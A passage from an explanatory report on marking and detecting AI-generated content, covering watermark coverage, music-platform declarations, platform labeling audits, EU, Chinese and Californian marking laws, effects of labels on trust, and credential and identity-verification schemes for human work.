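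Credentials can also make human work look more AI-generated than it is. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could add an AI signature to them. For text, the risk is small if Claude only cleans up a few sentences. Image files that Claude produces carry the same credential whether Claude made the picture or only processed it, so a chart that a person drew and asked Claude to convert would have it too.

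### Declarations by creators

In music, labels and distributors can declare AI use in the data they send to streaming services with each recording. DDEX (Digital Data Exchange), an industry standards body that maintains formats for this data, has an AI disclosure standard that lets them state whether AI contributed to the vocals, the instruments or the post-production. Spotify announced in September 2025 that it would show this information in song credits. In July 2026, several industry organizations also announced plans for a voluntary AI badge, as Kielty (2026) reports in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds*.

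Declarations suit mixed work, which detectors handle badly. A declaration on Huang Tingting's song could have shown listeners that AI had only processed the arrangement, although declarations contain only what people are willing to state.

Houghton (2026), in *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Exposes Huge Disclosure Gap*, concludes from SubmitHub's analysis of a million tracks that self-reporting alone isn't sufficient, because 31% of the artists with flagged tracks denied using AI. The detector flagged 38.5% of the tracks. If it wrongly flags 1% of human tracks, less than 2% of its flags are false. If it wrongly flags 5%, about 8% are. For every denial to be true, it would have to wrongly flag about one human track in six. Unless the artists who answered were very unlike the rest, most of the denials came from people who were hiding their use of AI or didn't know about it.

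*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, even when the audience already suspected it. On a music service that bans or hides AI tracks, an uploader who declares AI use also loses most of the possible audience. If the service treats songs it catches the same way as songs people declare, an uploader who lies is no worse off than one who declares, and sometimes avoids detection. The service could punish undeclared AI more severely, but a false flag would then also accuse an honest musician of lying.

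### How much unmarked work is human

A platform can trust a readable AI mark much more than the absence of one. If 9,000 of 10,000 uploads are synthetic and 80% of those carry a mark the platform can read, it can label 7,200 of them. The other 1,800 stay in the unmarked pool with the 1,000 human works, so only about 36% of that pool is human.

| Synthetic items with a readable mark | Synthetic items left unmarked | Share of unmarked items that are human |
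|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 18% |
| 69% | 2,790 | 26% |
| 80% | 1,800 | 36% |
| 95% | 450 | 69% |
| 99% | 90 | 92% |

The second row shows what declarations alone would achieve if 31% of synthetic work went undeclared. An unmarked item is more likely human than synthetic only when marks cover more than 89% of synthetic work. For 95% of unmarked items to be human, marks would have to cover 99.4%.

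A detector can check the items that carry no mark. If it caught 95% of the 1,800 unmarked AI items and wrongly flagged 1% of the human works, 92% of the items that passed both checks would be human. But the unmarked AI items are probably harder to detect than average, because many would come from obscure generators or from people who want to hide the origin of their work. If the detector caught only half of them, 52% of the items that passed would be human.

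*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) found that only 38% of 50 widely used image generators marked their output adequately. For text, MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* reported in summer 2026 that ChatGPT, which half of the consumers in its survey used, still had no watermark. People can also run openly published models on their own computers, where nobody can make them keep a watermark on.

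Coverage in music depends mostly on one company, since Tidal attributes 94% of its flagged tracks to Suno. If 90% of uploads were synthetic and platforms could read a mark on every Suno track but no others, 65% of unmarked uploads would be human. If platforms could instead read marks from every generator except Suno, 11% of unmarked uploads would be human.

### What platforms do with the marks

Platforms sometimes fail to label even marked files. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted AI-generated images and videos to check whether platforms labeled them. In its October 2025 test, five platforms correctly labeled 169 of 516 posts. In its second test, in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. Some failures began with the generator, because Meta did not seem to be attaching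 Content Credentials to pictures from its own AI website.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test for *Drowning in AI Slop* on September 21, 2026. They asked ten AI tools for a realistic image or video of a person walking down the street and uploaded the 17 resulting files to Instagram, TikTok, X and, for the videos, YouTube. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signals. A day later, the platforms had labeled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

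| Platform | Uploads labeled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |

Instagram did far better than in March, though the two tests used different files and tools. Every platform labeled Google's files. TikTok did not label OpenAI's, which carried both Content Credentials and SynthID, and X did not label those from Meta or from TikTok's sister app CapCut. Whether a file was labeled therefore depended on the combination of generator and platform, as well as on whether the file had a mark.

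If the 61% labeling rate held when 90% of posts were synthetic, only 22% of unlabeled posts would be human. Real uploads may be labeled less often than test files, because people often edit or repost them. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected posts with search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", examined 400 of them by hand and identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had an AI label on the platform. They defined deepfakes as realistic generated or manipulated content that viewers could take for genuine. The sample is small, and the researchers counted only clear cases, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

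The researchers also downloaded the files they had posted. Most of the original metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checkers could still read their watermarks. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. A labeled video saved from another platform and reposted elsewhere will usually carry less evidence than the original. The labels are also easy to miss. On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels the team found appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

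Platforms can remove synthetic content or reduce its visibility as well as label it. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, analyzed an EU database in which platforms report their moderation decisions. By April 2026 it contained about 153 million decisions in the category "synthetic media", including about 130 million removals, 19 million reductions in visibility and 1.4 million labels. These figures don't show that platforms removed the posts because they were synthetic, and they leave out labels that platforms didn't report.

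A person whose human-made work is labeled as AI-generated may have little recourse. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) studied social media platforms' policies and found that only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, offered a way to appeal such a label. YouTube now lets creators remove labels applied by its own detection system, but not those based on more reliable signals. This makes sense for a song or video with a generator's mark, but it doesn't help someone whose own footage picked up a mark during editing.

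### Marking laws in the EU, China and California

Until recently, companies marked AI output voluntarily. Three large jurisdictions now require it.

| | Duties of AI companies | Duties of publishers and platforms | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Put machine-readable marks on generated text, images, audio and video | Professional users must label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest | In force since August 2, 2026, and since December 2 for the marking of output from older systems |
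| China | Add visible labels and hidden metadata | Platforms must check uploads and label them | In force since September 1, 2025 |
| California | Put hidden disclosures in images, audio and video, and offer a free detection tool | Large platforms must show provenance data and may not knowingly strip it | AI companies since August 2, 2026; platforms from January 1, 2027 |

Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply with the EU rules in Article 50 of the AI Act. The code calls for at least two kinds of mark, such as signed metadata plus a watermark, but only one is needed for plain text, which can't carry metadata. AI companies that sign the code must offer a way to detect their output, normally free, and must make their watermark checkers work together by February 2,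 2027, which would remove the need to query each company separately. A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output (Jarovsky, 2026), so the audits described above all predate the full rule. The European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the code's section for AI companies on November 18, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither Suno nor its competitor Udio was on the list. Companies must mark their output whether or not they sign, but those that don't sign have to show regulators that their own methods are good enough.

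Even full compliance would leave much synthetic content unmarked. The code exempts text shorter than about 150 words from watermarking, and most product reviews and comments are shorter than that. The law exempts tools that only help with standard editing. It also doesn't require anyone to label content from before August 2026, and Deezer had counted most of its 42 million AI tracks by then. People who post for purely personal reasons don't have to label deepfakes, and text on public matters needs no label if an editor has properly reviewed it and takes responsibility for it.

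Article 50 also doesn't require platforms to read the marks. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, lists prominent labels among the measures very large platforms can take against risks to society. Rijsbosch and colleagues call this a clear expectation but not a direct obligation.

China places more responsibility on platforms. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must label it as such. If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares AI use, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform detects signs of generation, it labels the file as suspected AI. Viewers can therefore judge from the label how strong the evidence is. A musician may still find a "suspected" label hard to contest, because the platform can apply it without any record of how the song was made.

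California's law applies to generators with more than a million monthly users and doesn't cover text. Its rule for platforms, due in January, addresses the stripping that Rijsbosch and colleagues observed. In August 2026 Indicator looked for the detection tools that AI companies now have to offer and found none for seven of the companies it checked. Only one of the tools it did find recognized all the images from its company's own generator.

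### How labels change trust in unlabeled work

People may take the absence of a label as evidence that a person made something. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that combined a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated picture. Labeling the AI pictures made people less likely to believe the claims that went with them, whether false or true. It also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. People used the labels, which described only where a picture came from, to judge whether the claim was true.

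Fact-checking warnings have a similar side effect, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. When only some false stories carry a warning, people find the others more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labeling policy. The paper also describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented human-written Airbnb profiles as either human-written or AI-written. Presenting profiles as AI-written lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of both, which is what they see on most platforms.

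These experiments may not predict how people behave when nine items in ten are synthetic. People tend to stop noticing constant warnings, and an article in Tech Policy Press argues that this applies to AI labels. They may instead become suspicious of everything, as the Reddit users who increasingly called real images AI-generated seem to have done. There is little evidence on behavior. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit of TikTok and Instagram, found no significant difference in engagement between labeled and unlabeled synthetic posts on TikTok, but people who label their own posts may differ from those who don't.

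More detailed disclosure may help, at least with partly generated work. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) presents a prototype in which creators mark the generated parts of an image and explain why they used AI. The 15 viewers who tried it paid more attention to partial edits, but those who thought well of a creator's disclosure didn't always trust what the image showed. That is sensible, because a frank account of how someone made a picture of a war doesn't establish what happened there.

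### Credentials for human work

Once most uploads are synthetic, it may be more useful to mark the human ones. A platform could give a credential to works with good evidence of human origin, such as a camera's signature or a recording session that somebody has checked. Suppose 20% of human works have one and 0.1% of synthetic works get one wrongly. If 9,000 of 10,000 uploads are synthetic, 200 human works and 9 synthetic ones have credentials, so a work with a credential is about 96% likely to be human.

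The other 800 human works and 8,991 synthetic works have no credential, so a work without one is about 8% likely to be human, down from 10% before the scheme existed. The drop is small because few human works have credentials. If 80% of human works had them, a work without one would be only about 2% likely to be human, even though the people who made the remaining 200 had done nothing differently.

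| Human works with a credential | Synthetic works that get one wrongly | Chance that a work with one is human | Chance that a work without one is human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 96% | 8% |
| 20% | 1% | 69% | 8% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 99% | 2% |

The scheme has to be very hard to cheat, because if 1% of synthetic works wrongly got a credential, almost a third of credentialed works would be synthetic. With the figures in the top row and a synthetic share of 99%, only 67% of credentialed works would be human, because the "human" verdict would then be rare.

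Professionals would probably get credentials first. A press photographer can buy a camera that signs its pictures, and a band on a label has a studio and people who can vouch for it. A teenager with an old phone, or a songwriter who records on cassette, has less evidence of this kind. A platform can reduce the harm to people without credentials by using credentials only to clear people, for example when they appeal against a flag, and by accepting many kinds of evidence. If it recommends only works with credentials, a voluntary scheme becomes compulsory for anyone who wants an audience there.

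### Checking that an account belongs to a person or a known artist

The weakest way to check an account holder's identity is to send a code to a phone number. A stronger check compares a government document with a live photo of the user, or scans a unique physical feature such as the iris. For an established artist, the platform can look for a link from the artist's official website or ask the record label. This protects against impersonation, because nobody else can then add songs to the artist's page. None of these checks shows that the account holder made the work, because a verified musician can still upload a thousand AI-generated songs.

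Identity checks are useful mainly because they keep people from opening new accounts to escape other rules, such as curl's bans or a limit on submissions. Suppose 90 people upload 270,000 synthetic songs a month to a music service that also receives 30,000 human ones. If everyone has to verify their identity and may upload only 30 songs a month, the synthetic share falls from 90% to about 8%. But if the synthetic songs came from 90,000 hobbyists uploading three each, the limit would block none of the songs.

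The main objection to verified identities is privacy. A dissident, a whistleblower or someone hiding from a violent partner may have good reason to publish anonymously, and stored documents can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at an outside company might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Iris scans raise further worries because people can't change their irises after a leak. World, a company that scans irises to give each person one digital ID, has had to stop collecting scans in several countries, including Spain and Kenya.

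Cryptography can partly protect people's privacy when websites verify them. An issuer, such as a government office or a bank, can check a person once and put a credential on their phone. The phone then proves to a website that its owner holds a valid credential, without revealing which one, and creates a pseudonym that works only on that site. The site can limit or ban the pseudonym, but it can't learn the person's name or link the account to accounts elsewhere. This protects people from the site better than from the issuer, which still knows who applied and may be able to refuse or revoke credentials. A government could use that power to silence a critic.

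Identity checks also exclude people. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and others have documents that a foreign website won't accept. Accepting several issuers and alternatives to official documents, such as arXiv's endorsements, would include more people, but each extra route gives cheaters another way to cheat. Some people will also sell or lend their identities.

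A platform can avoid much of this harm by requiring verification only for activities that few honest newcomers need. An unverified musician might be allowed to release ten songs a month, enough for an album, while a distributor that delivers thousands would have to prove who it is and who its artists are. Bulk uploaders could split their songs among unverified accounts, so the limit has to apply to each phone number or payment card as well as each account. A person with neither would need another way to join, such as a recommendation from an existing member.
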